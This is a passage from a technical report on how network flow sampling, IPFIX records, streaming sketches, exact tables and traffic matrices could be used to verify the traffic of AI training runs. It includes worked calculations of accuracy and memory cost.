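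Combining the port counter with the samples gives a more accurate estimate than the samples alone. The counter gives the exact number of packets on the port, so the samples are needed only to estimate each flow's share. If a flow accounts for a share *s* of the samples, Phaal and Panchen's fuller calculation multiplies the error by √(1 − *s*). In their example, a million packets pass through a network, which samples 2,500 of them, and 1,000 of those are voice traffic. Voice makes up 40 percent of the samples, so the error is 4.8 percent instead of 6.2 percent.

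Using the counter helps most when one flow dominates a port, as often happens in training. If 360 of 400 samples come from one flow, the simple formula gives an error of 10 percent for that flow, and using the counter reduces it to 3.3 percent.

A verifier can also use counters to check the samples. Multiplying the number of samples from a port by N should give roughly the counter's total. If the estimate falls well short, the agent may have dropped samples, or the switch may be sampling at a different rate from the one it reports.

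Counters can also show that a server took little or no part in a training run. In the example, each server sends about 518 TB a day if a step takes one second. If the counter on a server's network port shows 100 GB for the whole day, the server can't have taken part in that run for more than 17 steps, provided the counter is genuine and the server has no other connection. Sampling error doesn't affect this conclusion.

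The main weakness of counters is that they average over time. A 400 Gb/s port at full speed sends the 6 GB in 0.12 seconds, then is idle until the next step. A reading every 2 seconds shows 12 GB each time, just as it would for a steady 6 GB a second. In a post about its own monitoring products, NVIDIA similarly criticizes polling every few seconds because it can miss faults that last only milliseconds. Verifiers care less about brief faults than about the rhythm of the training steps, which slow polling would also hide.

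### How IPFIX turns packets into flow records

sFlow leaves it to the collector to work out which packets belong together. With IPFIX, the switch does this itself. Claise, Trammell and Aitken (2013), in *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol*, divide the job between a metering process, which builds the flow records, and an exporting process, which sends them.

The metering process keeps one entry per flow in an in-memory table called the flow cache. It updates the entry with each packet in the flow, much as a tap updates its message records. When the flow ends or a timer runs out, the switch exports the entry as a flow record and deletes it from the cache.

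In IPFIX, the switch defines the record format by first sending a template that lists the fields and their lengths. The records that follow contain only the values. A record with addresses, ports, protocol, queue pair, byte and packet counts, and start and end times takes up about 50 bytes. If a port had 100 active flows and the switch exported a record for each one every second, the records would total about 18 MB an hour, regardless of the port's speed.

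The timers greatly affect what a verifier can learn. Nokia's switch documentation gives default timers of 15 seconds for idle flows and 30 minutes for active ones. In a training run, the same queue pairs can stay in use for days. If a step takes one second, the 15-second timer never runs out, and the switch exports a record of the flow only every 30 minutes. A single record for A to B would then show the correct total of 10.8 TB, but not the 1,800 separate steps that produced it. To see the steps, the verifier and prover would have to agree on a much shorter timer for active flows.

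Building flow records from every packet is demanding because the switch must look up each packet in a flow table, and a switch with 64 ports at 800 Gb/s can receive about 1.5 billion full-size packets a second. Most switches therefore sample packets first and build records from the samples, which the IPFIX standard allows. On most Arista switches that support IPFIX, software on the main processor turns the samples into flow records. A device can also avoid a large table by using sketches, which are small fixed-size data structures that it updates for every packet.

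The counts in such a record are N times the number of samples, with the same error as before. Google scales the counts in its cloud flow logs this way. Google's *VPC Flow Logs understanding byte and packet counts* warns that the error is larger for small or short-lived flows and advises customers to combine logs to get more samples.

Zseby and colleagues also describe a compromise called "sample and hold." Each packet from an unknown flow has a small chance of opening an entry, and the switch then counts every later packet in that flow. If the chance is one in 20,000, the switch misses about 20,000 packets, or 82 MB, before it starts counting. This is 1.4 percent of the 6 GB that A sends B in one step, and a negligible part of an hour's traffic if the entry stays open. The method suits training because the flows are few and large. However, the switch still has to look up the flow of every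 packet, so the method saves memory but not processing.

### Support for RoCEv2 in 2026

Ordinary flow records describe RoCEv2 traffic poorly. The destination port is always the same, so a standard flow key can separate two transfers between the same servers only if their source ports differ. The queue pair would separate them, but IPFIX has no field for it, as Lin and Zhang (2026) note in *Export of RoCEv2 Base Transport Header (BTH) Information*. Their draft standard proposes eight new fields, including the operation code, both queue pair numbers and the packet sequence number. Such drafts last six months at most, and this one was due to expire on August 31, 2026.

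Lin and Zhang also warn that queue pair numbers can reveal sensitive details of a network's layout, and they recommend encrypting the records whenever they leave the operator's security domain. Under a verification agreement, the operator would deliberately share these records outside that domain.

Vendors haven't waited for a standard. On April 1, 2026, Arista announced sampled flow tracking that recognizes RoCEv2 and exports the results through IPFIX, which it recommends for monitoring AI workloads.

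sFlow needs no new fields because a 128-byte sample already contains the whole base transport header. The collector only needs software that can decode it. sFlow-RT's *AI Metrics*, an add-on for an sFlow collector, reports on RoCEv2 traffic from operations such as all-reduce. In February 2026, a talk at NANOG, a conference of North American network operators, covered monitoring RoCEv2 with sFlow.

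All of these tools are meant to help operators find faults in their own networks, but at least one cloud provider also uses flow records to reconstruct the timelines of training jobs. An outside verifier would have additional problems, including the prover's control of the switch and its settings. Copying the traffic to a second switch that the verifier controls wouldn't necessarily solve this. On Arista's equipment, for example, a port set up to collect traffic from taps produces no sFlow samples.

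### What sampling misses

Sampling most obviously misses small flows. The probability that it misses every packet in a flow of *m* packets is about e<sup>−*m*/N</sup>. A 100 KB web page takes about 70 packets of ordinary internet size, so sampling one packet in 20,000 has only about a one in 290 chance of catching any of them. According to slides from a 2018 SharkFest, a conference for users of the Wireshark packet analyzer, sFlow also can't identify the quietest senders on a network, reconstruct a session or detect attacks that deliberately send very little traffic.

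In training, by contrast, the flow from A to B sends more packets in one step than 20,000 such web pages. Even at NVIDIA's default sampling rate of one packet in 400,000, a step yields three or four samples on average, and only about one step in 40 yields none. At one step per second, that adds up to about 316,000 samples a day.

The way the operator divides the traffic also matters little. If the software splits one transfer into 16 flows, as Meta's did, the error depends only on the total number of samples across all 16. Packet spraying is harmless too, as long as every path has a sampling point.

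Sampling affects exact timing more. On a port at full speed, the first sample of a burst arrives about 1.7 milliseconds after the burst begins at a sampling rate of one packet in 20,000, and 33 milliseconds after at one in 400,000. The burst in the example lasts 120 milliseconds, so the lower rate would make its measured start and end much less precise. A flow record built from samples has the same problem, since its start and end times are those of the first and last sampled packets.

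sFlow can add a further delay. In the output that IPng shows, the clock reading applies to a whole message, which may hold several samples. Arista's default message size of 1,400 bytes has room for about seven samples. If an agent waited to fill each message, the seven samples would span about 12 milliseconds of traffic at the higher rate and 230 at the lower one, which is longer than the burst.

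Repetition makes up for some of the lost detail. Each training step produces nearly the same traffic as the one before, so an analyst can overlay hundreds of steps and recover a pattern too faint to see in any single step. This works only if the steps are regular and the timestamps are good enough to align them.

Training that synchronizes rarely would be harder to detect. If four distant sites exchanged 6 GB each once an hour, sampling one in 400,000 packets would collect about 88 samples per flow in a day, with an error of 21 percent. The samples would still show that the sites exchange data, but the daily volume would be only about 144 GB per site, small enough that it could be mistaken for a routine backup.

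## Streaming sketches that find the largest flows

Sampling discards almost every packet, so its estimates are poor over short periods. If one flow makes up 1 percent of the traffic on a full 400 Gb/s port and the switch samples one packet in 20,000, it samples that flow about six times in a second, and the estimate has an error of 79 percent. A sketch counts every packet, using a small, fixed set of counters that many flows share.

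Sketches address the heavy-hitter problem, which is to find every flow that carries more than a stated fraction of all the bytes in a window. The monitor can't store the packets and read them again, so it has to find these flows in a single pass, using memory that doesn't grow with the number of flows. Fewer than 100 flows can each carry over 1 percent of the bytes, but nobody can tell in advance which of perhaps millions of flows they will be.

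A sketch with fixed memory can't give exact answers for every possible stream of packets, so the designer chooses how much error to accept. The designer sets ε, the largest acceptable error as a fraction of the window's total bytes, and δ, the acceptable chance that an estimate's error exceeds ε.

### Count-Min, worked by hand

Cormode and Muthukrishnan (2003) introduced Count-Min, probably the best-known sketch, in *An Improved Data Stream Summary*. It is a grid of counters with *d* rows and *w* columns, all starting at zero. Each row has its own hash function, a fixed formula that turns a flow's key into a column number that looks random. When a packet arrives, the monitor finds its flow's counter in each row and adds the packet's length to it. To estimate a flow's bytes, the monitor takes the smallest of that flow's *d* counters.

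Suppose four flows pass a tap in one window. Two are 6,000 MB transfers from the four-server example, A to B and C to D. The others are a 400 MB backup and 50 MB of log messages. The sketch has two rows of four counters, and the hash functions happen to assign the flows to the columns shown here. Each line gives the counters, in MB, after the monitor has added one more flow.

| Flow added | Row 1, col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Row 2, col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 |
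|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 |
| C to D, 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Backup, 400 | 0 | 6,400 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 400 |
| Logs, 50 | 0 | 6,450 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,050 | 0 | 6,000 | 400 |

In row 1, the flow from A to B shares a counter with the backup and the logs, so that counter reads 6,450 MB. In row 2 it has its own counter, so taking the smaller value gives the correct 6,000 MB. The estimates for C to D and for the backup are also exact. The logs share a counter with a large flow in both rows, so their estimate is 6,050 MB instead of 50 MB.

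Errors in Count-Min always go in this direction. Other flows can only add to a counter, so the estimate is never too low. How far it can be too high depends on the size of the grid, which follows from the tolerances:

*w* = e/ε and *d* = ln(1/δ), both rounded up, where e ≈ 2.718

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the sketch needs 2,719 columns and 5 rows, or 13,595 counters. A 400 Gb/s port running at full rate can overflow a 4-byte counter in under a tenth of a second, so each counter needs 8 bytes. The whole sketch takes about 109 kB, regardless of the number of flows. In a one-second window of 50 GB, the estimate for a flow is at most 50 MB too high, with a probability of at least 99 percent.

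The proof starts with a single row, in which each other flow has a 1/*w* chance of landing on the same counter. On average, other flows therefore add at most 1/*w* of the window's total bytes to that counter, or 18 MB in this case. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative exceeds e times its average with a probability of at most 1/e. Since *w* = e/ε, e times the average is ε times the total, or 50 MB, so the excess in one row is above that with a probability of at most 37 percent. The final estimate is that far off only if all five rows are, which has a probability of at most e<sup>−5</sup>, or 0.7 percent.

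Using e as the base gives the smallest grid, but Cormode and Muthukrishnan note that other bases may be more convenient. With base 2, the same tolerances need 2,000 columns and 7 rows. Rounding up to 2,048 columns lets the hardware read a column number directly from 11 bits of the hash, and the sketch grows only to 115 kB.

The 99 percent applies to each flow separately, so a verifier who looks up 10,000 flows should allow for up to about 70 estimates exceeding the margin. To keep all 10,000 within it with 99 percent probability, the sketch needs 14 rows and about 305 kB. The guarantee also assumes that the traffic doesn't depend on the hash functions, so a prover who knew them in advance could choose flows that mislead the sketch.

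### Recovering the names of the flows

The grid doesn't store flow keys, so it can give an estimate for a flow only if someone supplies that flow's key. Cormode and Muthukrishnan solve this by keeping a short list of flows next to the sketch. After each packet, the monitor estimates the size of that packet's flow and adds the flow to the list if the estimate is above the threshold. As the total grows, the monitor removes flows that have fallen below the threshold.

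With a threshold of 1 percent and ε = 0.001, the list includes every flow above 500 MB in the one-second window and, with high probability, none below 450 MB. It therefore holds at most about 111 flows. This error suits a verifier because the list may include flows slightly below the threshold but never omits one above it.

### Count Sketch, Misra-Gries and Space-Saving

Count Sketch, an earlier design, can overestimate or underestimate a flow's size. It uses the same grid, but each row has a second hash function that gives every flow a plus or minus sign. The monitor adds the lengths of packets from plus flows to their counters and subtracts those from minus flows. To estimate a flow's size, it multiplies the flow's counter in each row by the flow's sign in that row, then takes the median of the results. Other flows on the same counter are as likely to push a row's result up as down, so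 each row's estimate is unbiased.

Count Sketch's error depends on the second moment of the traffic, which is the sum of the squares of the flows' byte counts. In one row, the standard deviation of the error is at most the square root of the second moment, divided by √*w*. If 10,000 equal flows share the 50 GB, each carries 5 MB and the square root of the second moment is 500 MB. With 2,719 columns, the standard deviation is about 9.6 MB, compared with an average excess of 18 MB in one row of Count-Min. When all flows are the same size, the two figures are equal if there are as many flows as columns, and Count Sketch does better if there are more.

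Neither sketch can usefully estimate the flows in that example, because both errors are larger than the flows. Cormode and Muthukrishnan also note that Count Sketch needs memory proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for Count-Min, although Count Sketch's ε applies to the square root of the second moment, which is never larger than the total.

Misra-Gries and Space-Saving both keep a table with a fixed number of entries, *k*, each holding a flow's name and count. In the simplest case, where all packets are the same size, a packet whose flow is already in the table adds one to that flow's count, and a new flow takes a free entry if there is one.

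The methods differ when the table is full and a packet arrives from a flow that isn't in it. Misra-Gries subtracts one from every entry, discards the new packet, and frees any entry that reaches zero. Each time, this leaves *k* + 1 more packets uncounted (one from each entry, plus the new one). It can happen at most *N*/(*k* + 1) times in a stream of *N* packets, so no flow's count can be too low by more than that. Space-Saving gives the new flow the entry with the smallest count and adds one to that count. The counts always sum to *N*, so the smallest is at most *N*/*k*, and no count can be too high by more than that.

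With 1,000 entries, both methods have a deterministic error bound of 50 MB in the same one-second window. A 32-byte entry can hold a RoCEv2 flow's key and a byte count with some room to spare, so the table takes 32 kB.

| Method | Memory for 50 GB of traffic | Error in a flow's bytes | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | 32 bytes per flow | None | Every flow and its bytes |
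| Count-Min | 109 kB | Too high by at most 50 MB, with 99% probability | An estimate for any key the reader supplies |
| Count Sketch | 109 kB for the same grid | Either direction; depends on the second moment | An estimate for any key the reader supplies |
| Misra-Gries | 32 kB | Too low by at most 50 MB | Up to 1,000 named flows, including all above 50 MB |
| Space-Saving | 32 kB | Too high by at most 50 MB | Up to 1,000 named flows, including all above 50 MB |

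If the window contains at most 1,000 flows, the Misra-Gries and Space-Saving tables never run out of room, so all their counts are exact. This matters for training traffic, which consists of few flows.

### Adding up sketches from many taps

Adding the matching counters of two Count-Min sketches gives exactly the sketch that a single monitor would have made from all the traffic, provided both sketches have the same numbers of rows and columns and use the same hash functions. The same is true of Count Sketch. If the operator sprays a flow's packets across several paths, adding the sketches from every path gives an estimate for the whole flow. To merge Misra-Gries tables, the verifier adds the counts for matching names, then subtracts the (*k* + 1)th largest count from every entry and drops those that reach zero or less.

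Merging sketches saves storage but doesn't improve accuracy. The merged sketch has the same ε, but ε now applies to the combined total. A thousand full ports carry 50 TB in a second, so the merged sketch could be wrong by 50 GB on a single flow, which is everything one port can send in that time. Reducing that error to 50 MB would take a thousand times as many columns, or 109 MB of memory. A thousand separate sketches also take 109 MB, and adding up their estimates for a flow is never less accurate than using the merged sketch's estimate.

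Merging sketches over time is particularly weak for training traffic because the same flows recur in every window, and with fixed hash functions they collide with the same neighbors every time. After an hour of merging one-second sketches, the estimate for a flow that makes up 1 percent of the traffic can still be 10 percent too high. With sampling of one packet in 20,000, the error for that flow would fall from 79 percent to about 1.3 percent over the same hour. Changing the hash functions for each window would vary the collisions, but the sketches could then no longer be added together.

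Sketches can also be subtracted, and the difference between two hours' sketches is a sketch of how much each flow changed. Some of those changes are negative, so the smallest counter is no longer a safe estimate, and Cormode and Muthukrishnan instead use the median of the flow's counters across the rows. The estimate can then be too high or too low, and their error bound is three times as wide.

### Sketches at full network speed

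A sketch is only useful if it can keep up with the packets, and programmable switches are the fastest place to run one. They pass each packet through a series of stages, each with its own small memory. *DUNE* (Wei, Tian and colleagues, 2022) explains that on Tofino, a programmable switch chip, a packet can access each block of counters only once, in a single simple update. Count-Min fits this limit well because each row can occupy its own block, but Space-Saving doesn't because finding the smallest of 1,000 entries would take far more than one access.

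HashPipe, an algorithm for programmable switches, approximates Space-Saving with a chain of small tables. A new flow always enters the first table, and the flow that held its place moves to the next. In each later table, the larger of the arriving flow and the flow already in its place stays, and the smaller moves on. Small flows eventually drop out of the last table. On an internet trace with more than 400,000 flows, HashPipe identified 95 percent of the 300 largest with less than 80 kB of memory.

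Sketches can take up much of a switch's hardware, which also has to forward traffic. Namkung, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SketchLib*, reduced the hardware resources that sketches need by up to 96 percent without losing accuracy. *DUNE* moves the counters off the switch by putting small pieces of the sketch into passing packets for the receiving server to reassemble. This slowed the switch's forwarding by less than 0.36 percent, but it would be a poor fit for verification because the sketch would travel in the prover's packets to the prover's servers.

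Software is slower but easier to change. In *NitroSketch*, Liu, Ben-Basat and colleagues (2019) ran Count-Min with five rows of 1,000 counters on one processor core, alongside a software switch. It handled fewer than 10 million packets a second, short of the 14.9 million that a 10 Gb/s link can carry when every packet is 64 bytes. In a similar sketch, computing hashes took 37 percent of the processor's time.

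NitroSketch skips most of this work by updating only a random selection of rows for each packet and making those updates correspondingly larger. It randomly draws how many updates to skip next, so it does not need a separate random choice for every packet. It kept up with 40 Gb/s on a single thread, and in a comparison with another system it processed more than 83 million packets a second. However, random updates can leave a count too low, so a verifier who uses this method with Count-Min loses the guarantee of finding every heavy hitter.

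These speeds are more encouraging for training traffic than the link rates suggest, because the work depends on the number of packets. A 400 Gb/s port sends only about 12 million full-size packets a second, fewer than the 10 Gb/s link in Liu and colleagues' worst case. A monitoring server would still need to receive 50 GB/s from the tap, unless the tap removed the payloads first.

A server can also divide the packets among several cores, each with its own sketch, and merge the results. Zhang, Chen and Liu found in *OctoSketch* that merging becomes the bottleneck if the results must always be current. With 16 cores handling 150 million packets a second, matching the accuracy of a single sketch took about 30,000 merges a second, but the merging core could manage only about 3,000. In their design, each core sends only the counters that have changed by more than a set amount. This reduced errors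 by a factor of about 15.6 and increased throughput by up to 4.5 times. A verifier probably would not need this design, because one summary a second from each of 1,000 taps requires only 1,000 merges a second, which a single core could handle if the sketches were of similar size.

Collecting the summaries from a whole data center is a separate problem. *Direct Telemetry Access* (Langlet, Ben-Basat and colleagues, 2022) has the switch next to the collecting server gather reports from all the other switches and write them straight into the server's memory. The design can also merge sketches on the way, but the hardware prototype does not implement this.

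### What researchers built in 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a production test comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. *FlowLog* (2026) describes a sketch that had run for more than six months on the company's data-center gateways, with peak traffic above 400 Gb/s. Chen, Cui and colleagues found that ordinary Count-Min counts bytes poorly when memory is tight. Byte totals grow so quickly that nearly 95 percent of the 8-bit counters overflowed on their traffic, and larger counters caused more collisions because fewer fit in memory.

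FlowLog solves this by counting in larger units and rounding at random. If a row counts in units of 1,024 bytes, a 1,483-byte packet is one unit with 459 bytes left over. The switch adds 1, then adds another 1 with probability 459/1,024, so the count is exactly right on average. The same method would help on an accelerator's port. At 50 GB/s, a 4-byte counter fills up in 86 milliseconds if it counts single bytes, but lasts 88 seconds if it counts in units of 1,024 bytes. The 109 kB sketch could then use 4-byte counters and shrink to about 54 kB.

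FlowLog gets the names of flows by copying one packet from each new flow to a server, which matches them with the counters. Chen and colleagues limit all monitoring data to 1 percent of normal traffic, and report that other complete systems used up to 20 percent in their tests. They also label each sketch with its window, because the parts of the switch that read and update the counters run on different clocks. Six months in production is good evidence that a sketch can be reliable, but peak traffic was no more than one accelerator's port can carry, and gateway traffic is quite different from traffic between accelerators.

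Several other recent designs separate large flows from small ones, as the older Elastic Sketch did with a table for large flows and a Count-Min sketch for the rest. *PSketch* (Dai, Guo and Wang, 2025) adds an exact table for flows that a program registers in advance, and gives training flows as an example. On a 10 Gb/s internet trace, PSketch counted every packet of the registered flows and correctly identified 96 percent of the 50 largest other flows, while reducing throughput by 0.7 percent.

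PSketch runs inside a server's operating system, which RoCEv2 transfers bypass, so it would have to run on a separate machine that receives packets from a tap. Its division between registered flows and the rest is still attractive for verification, because the prover could register the flows of its declared work and the sketch would then show whether any large flow was missing from the list.

In *LLM-Sketch* (2025), Li, Hu and colleagues use a language model to predict from a packet's header whether its flow will become large. They report average accuracy 7.5 times better than earlier methods, but the implementation is in Python and doesn't run at network speed. *Sketch Disaggregation Across Time and Space* (2025) proposes splitting one sketch into fragments that fit into whatever memory several switches have free at the moment.

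### When an exact table is enough

Researchers usually test these methods on internet traffic, where there may be millions of flows and most are tiny. For training traffic, the simplest alternative is a table with one entry per flow, which has no error.

Two formulas describe how flows share counters in the 109 kB Count-Min sketch as the number of flows grows. *Locality-Sensitive Sketching for Resilient Network Flow Monitoring* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the expected share of counters that hold more than one flow. Li and colleagues give the chance that a flow has at least one counter to itself, in which case its estimate is exact.

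| Flows in the window | Exact table at 32 bytes per flow | Counters with more than one flow | Flows with an exact estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 kB | Under 0.1% | Practically all |
| 1,000 | 32 kB | 5% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 320 kB | 88% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 3.2 MB | Practically all | Practically none |

The exact table is smaller than the sketch up to about 3,400 flows, or about 1,700 if half of its entries are empty to keep lookups fast. It also needs only one hash and one update per packet instead of five. Liu and colleagues list a small exact table that handled 13 million packets a second on a software switch, just above the 12 million a full 400 Gb/s port needs. They found the speed fell below 10 million packets a second once there were 20 million flows and the table no longer fit in the processor's fastest memory.

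If each accelerator in a training run exchanges data with four partners, and the software splits each transfer into 16 flows, as Meta's did, a tap on its port would record 64 outgoing flows. An exact table of those flows fits in about 2 kB, and a switch with 32 such ports would need about 66 kB. Exporting the 64 entries every second produces about 7 MB an hour per port, compared with 390 MB for the Count-Min sketch. On ordinary training links, the sketch would therefore be larger and less accurate than the exact table.

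All-to-all traffic, in which every accelerator in a group sends data to every other, produces many more flows. In a group of 1,024 accelerators with 16 queue pairs for each partner, each port sends 16,368 flows, and the exact table grows to about 520 kB. A switch with 32 such ports would need about 17 MB. Operators have their own reasons to avoid using many more queue pairs, because network cards slow down when too many are active, by up to a factor of five according to Langlet and colleagues.

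A sketch doesn't solve this problem, because the flows in all-to-all traffic are often about the same size. Each of the 16,368 flows would carry about 3 MB in a full second, far below the sketch's 50 MB margin. More generally, suppose a verifier wants the size of a flow that makes up a share *s* of the traffic, with a relative error of at most *r*. That requires ε = *r* × *s*, and five rows of 8-byte counters then take less memory than an exact table only if

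number of flows > 3.4/(*r* × *s*)

For a flow with 1 percent of the traffic and an error of 10 percent, this gives the 3,400 flows above. But if all *n* flows are the same size, each has 1/*n* of the traffic, and the sketch is smaller only if the verifier accepts an error of 340 percent. Space-Saving similarly needs more entries than there are flows to guarantee an error below 100 percent. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are lower. Fu and colleagues propose a sketch that groups flows of similar size and reports the average for each counter. It might suit equal flows better, but they tested it on internet traffic.

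A coarser key is usually better. If the verifier counts bytes by source and destination address and ignores the queue pair, the 16,368 flows become 1,023 and the port's table shrinks to about 33 kB. The verifier can no longer separate traffic by queue pair, but that matters little for measuring volume.

Packet spraying also makes exact tables larger, but by a known amount. In a network with eight top-level switches, a tap at one of them would record nearly all the flows instead of about an eighth. The 2,048 flows from the switch with 32 ports would take about 66 kB at each of the eight taps instead of 8 kB. The verifier can add up exact tables from the eight taps as easily as it can add up sketches.

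Sketches make more sense at the edge of the data center, where a few large transfers may be hidden among a huge number of small connections. The site with 200,000 GPUs has an estimated 600 Gb/s of north-south traffic, or 270 TB an hour. If it has 10 million user connections in that hour, an exact table would take 320 MB. If a distant site received 6 GB of gradients in the same hour, the transfer would be about 0.002 percent of the total, and measuring it to within 10 percent would take a Count-Min sketch of about 49 MB.

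That is a real saving, though an ordinary server could hold either one. The choice of key matters more, because the prover could split the 6 GB among thousands of connections, each too small to notice. Counting bytes by destination network instead of by connection would add their traffic together, unless the prover also spread the transfer over many networks.

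## Summaries of who talks to whom, and when

The exact table that reduced a port's all-to-all record to 33 kB covers a single sender. Combining the tables of all senders gives a traffic matrix, which lists the bytes each source sent to each destination in a window. For one training step in the four-server example, only four of the 16 cells contain anything:

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
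| A | 0 | 6 GB | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 6 GB | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 GB |
| D | 6 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The traffic matrix grows with the square of the number of endpoints (here, the accelerators' network ports). With 100,000 endpoints, a dense matrix, which stores a number for every cell, has 10 billion cells. At 8 bytes per cell, that is 80 GB per window, or 288 TB an hour with one-second windows. Grouping the endpoints by racks of 72 leaves about 1,389 racks and 1.9 million cells, which reduces storage to 15 MB per window, or 56 GB an hour.

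Most cells in the dense matrix would be empty, though. If each accelerator sends data to four others, only 400,000 cells are filled. A list of those cells takes 6.4 MB per window, with 4 bytes each for the source and destination and 8 for the byte count. That is less than half the size of the dense rack matrix, and it keeps every pair of endpoints separate. All-to-all traffic in groups of 1,024 would fill about 102 million cells and take 1.6 GB, so grouping by rack saves storage in that case.

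### What grouping loses

Suppose A and B share one rack, and C and D share another. Each of the rack matrix's four cells is then 6 GB. The matrix would be the same if A sent 6 GB each to B and C, C sent 6 GB each to D and A, and B and D sent nothing. A verifier with only the rack matrix couldn't tell a ring of four servers from two servers that do all the sending.

Summaries of traffic between full racks are more ambiguous. If one rack sends another 432 GB in a five-minute window, each accelerator may have sent 6 GB to one counterpart, or 83 MB to each of the 72 accelerators in the other rack. A single accelerator with an 800 Gb/s port could also have sent all of it in 4.3 seconds. Shorter windows rule out some of these patterns. An 800 Gb/s port can send at most 100 GB in a second, so 432 GB in a one-second window must have come from at least five accelerators with such ports.

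Grouping also requires a list of the addresses in each rack, which the prover would normally supply. If the list is wrong, the rack matrix is wrong, even if every byte count is correct.

### Counting each packet once

No single tap records the whole matrix, so the verifier has to combine summaries from many taps. In a network with two layers of switches, adding up the totals from every link would count a packet between racks four times, as with full capture. A packet between two servers on the same switch crosses only two links, so dividing the sum by four would not correct it.

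The simplest remedy is to count packets only at the first hop, where they enter the network from the sending server. Each tap then records complete rows of the matrix, and no two taps record the same row, so the verifier can stack the rows without summing any entries. If the taps have to go on the links between the two layers of switches, the verifier can have them count only packets traveling upward. Traffic between servers on the same lower switch never reaches those links, so the matrix would omit it.

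*One Sketch to Rule Them All* (Liu, Manousis and colleagues, 2016) compares several ways to divide the counting among switches. Counting at the first hop gives correct totals but concentrates the work on the switches where traffic enters. The paper's design instead has a central controller assign each pair of endpoints to a switch on its path. Computing the assignments took 12.6 seconds on a laptop for a network with 18,906 pairs and eight flow keys. In an AI cluster, traffic enters at every lower-layer switch, so first-hop counting spreads the work fairly evenly and needs no controller.

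Splitting traffic over several paths can also hide the largest source if each switch reports only its largest flows. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, one source sends 10,000 packets over two paths and another sends 6,000 over a single path. Each of the first source's switches counts only 5,000 packets, so the second source looks like the largest. To avoid this mistake, the switches have to report all their counters so the controller can add them up. Liu and colleagues left random routing, which packet spraying resembles, for future work. First-hop counting avoids the problem because every packet from a server crosses that server's own link.

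Routing-oblivious methods work wherever the taps are. *Routing Oblivious Measurement Analytics* (Ben Basat, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes one based on random samples. Every switch has the same number of memory slots and uses the same two hash functions. The first hash assigns each packet to a slot, and the second gives it a number between 0 and 1. Each slot keeps the packet with the smallest number. To merge two switches' samples, the controller compares them slot by slot and keeps the packet with the smaller number.

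A packet that crosses several switches gets the same slot and the same number at each of them. If its number is 0.2 and no other packet in that slot has a smaller one, every switch on its path keeps it, but the merged sample contains it only once. The more packets a slot receives, the smaller its lowest number tends to be, so the controller can estimate the total number of packets from the numbers kept. It divides the sample size by that total to get the sampling rate, which it uses to scale up each flow's sampled packet count.

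The method requires each packet to cross at least one measuring switch, but the verifier doesn't need to know the routes, which is useful if the prover might misreport them. Another way to avoid double counting is to mark packets once they are counted, so that later switches skip them. Ben Basat and colleagues warn that an attacker could avoid detection by marking all its own packets, and a prover could do the same.

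On a trace of 32 million packets, the method used 0.5 MB of memory and estimated flow sizes with a typical error of 150 packets. That is accurate enough for large flows, but a training cluster may have hundreds of thousands of equally large flows. A million sampled packets spread evenly over 400,000 cells would give each cell only two or three samples. If each rack sends to four others, the rack-to-rack matrix has about 5,600 cells in use, and each would get about 180 samples, for a standard error of about 7 percent, or a margin of about 15 percent at 95 percent confidence.

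Like hash-based selection, the method also needs an identifier for each packet. In RoCEv2 the identifier depends on the sequence number, which can repeat after 1.4 seconds. In a longer window, two different packets with the same identifier would count as one. First-hop tables with exact counts are therefore the better choice if the verifier can choose where the taps go.

Summaries also make the data easier to collect. Langlet and colleagues calculate that a 6.4 Tb/s switch reporting on just 0.5 percent of its packets could send 19 million reports a second. When they tested a leading collection program, it spent 86 percent of its processing time organizing and storing reports. The complete rack matrix for 100,000 endpoints contains one number for every ten reports that one switch would send.

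### Counting distinct peers

A count of each endpoint's distinct peers can restore some of the detail lost in grouping. In the four-server ring, every server sends to one peer, whereas in the alternative pattern with the same rack matrix, A and C each send to two peers and B and D send to none. A 2-byte count for each of 100,000 endpoints would take only 200 kB per window.

The simplest way to count peers exactly is to keep one bit for every possible peer. In a cluster of 100,000 endpoints, this takes 12.5 kB per endpoint, or 1.25 GB in total. HyperLogLog is a sketch that estimates the number of distinct items in a stream using much less memory.

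HyperLogLog estimates the number of distinct peers by hashing each peer's address into a string of bits that looks random. About half of all such strings start with 1, a quarter with 01, and an eighth with 001. About one address in 1,024 has a hash that starts with nine zeros followed by a 1, so a longest run of nine zeros at the start of a hash suggests roughly a thousand distinct peers. More packets from the same peer don't change the estimate, because its address always has the same hash.

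One unusual hash could make this estimate far too high, so HyperLogLog divides the addresses among *m* registers. The first bits of the hash choose the register, which stores the longest run of zeros in the remaining bits. The final estimate uses a harmonic mean, which limits the influence of unusually high registers. The standard error is about

1.04/√*m*

With 1,024 registers of 6 bits each, the sketch takes 768 bytes and has an error of about 3.3 percent. Four times as many registers would halve the error. One sketch for each of 100,000 endpoints would take 77 MB.

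To merge HyperLogLog sketches from several taps, the verifier keeps the larger value in each register. This can't double-count a peer, so the taps can be anywhere in the network. In a ring, each accelerator has only a few peers, so a short list of them is exact and smaller than a sketch. HyperLogLog is more useful at the edge of the data center, where there may be millions of outside addresses.

A very rough count of connections may be enough. Meta (2023) describes a traffic monitor called Millisampler that estimates the number of active connections with a 128-bit sketch. The estimate is precise up to about a dozen connections and stops increasing at around 500. Meta found that distinguishing a few connections from dozens or hundreds was more useful than an exact count.

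### One sketch for several questions

Count-Min finds large flows and HyperLogLog counts distinct peers, but neither does both. With a universal sketch, the verifier can estimate several such statistics from one structure and choose which ones after the window has ended. UnivMon, built by Liu and colleagues, is the best-known example.

UnivMon keeps several copies of Count Sketch, called levels. Level 0 receives all flows, level 1 a random half of them, level 2 a random half of those, and so on. Each level also keeps a list of its largest flows.

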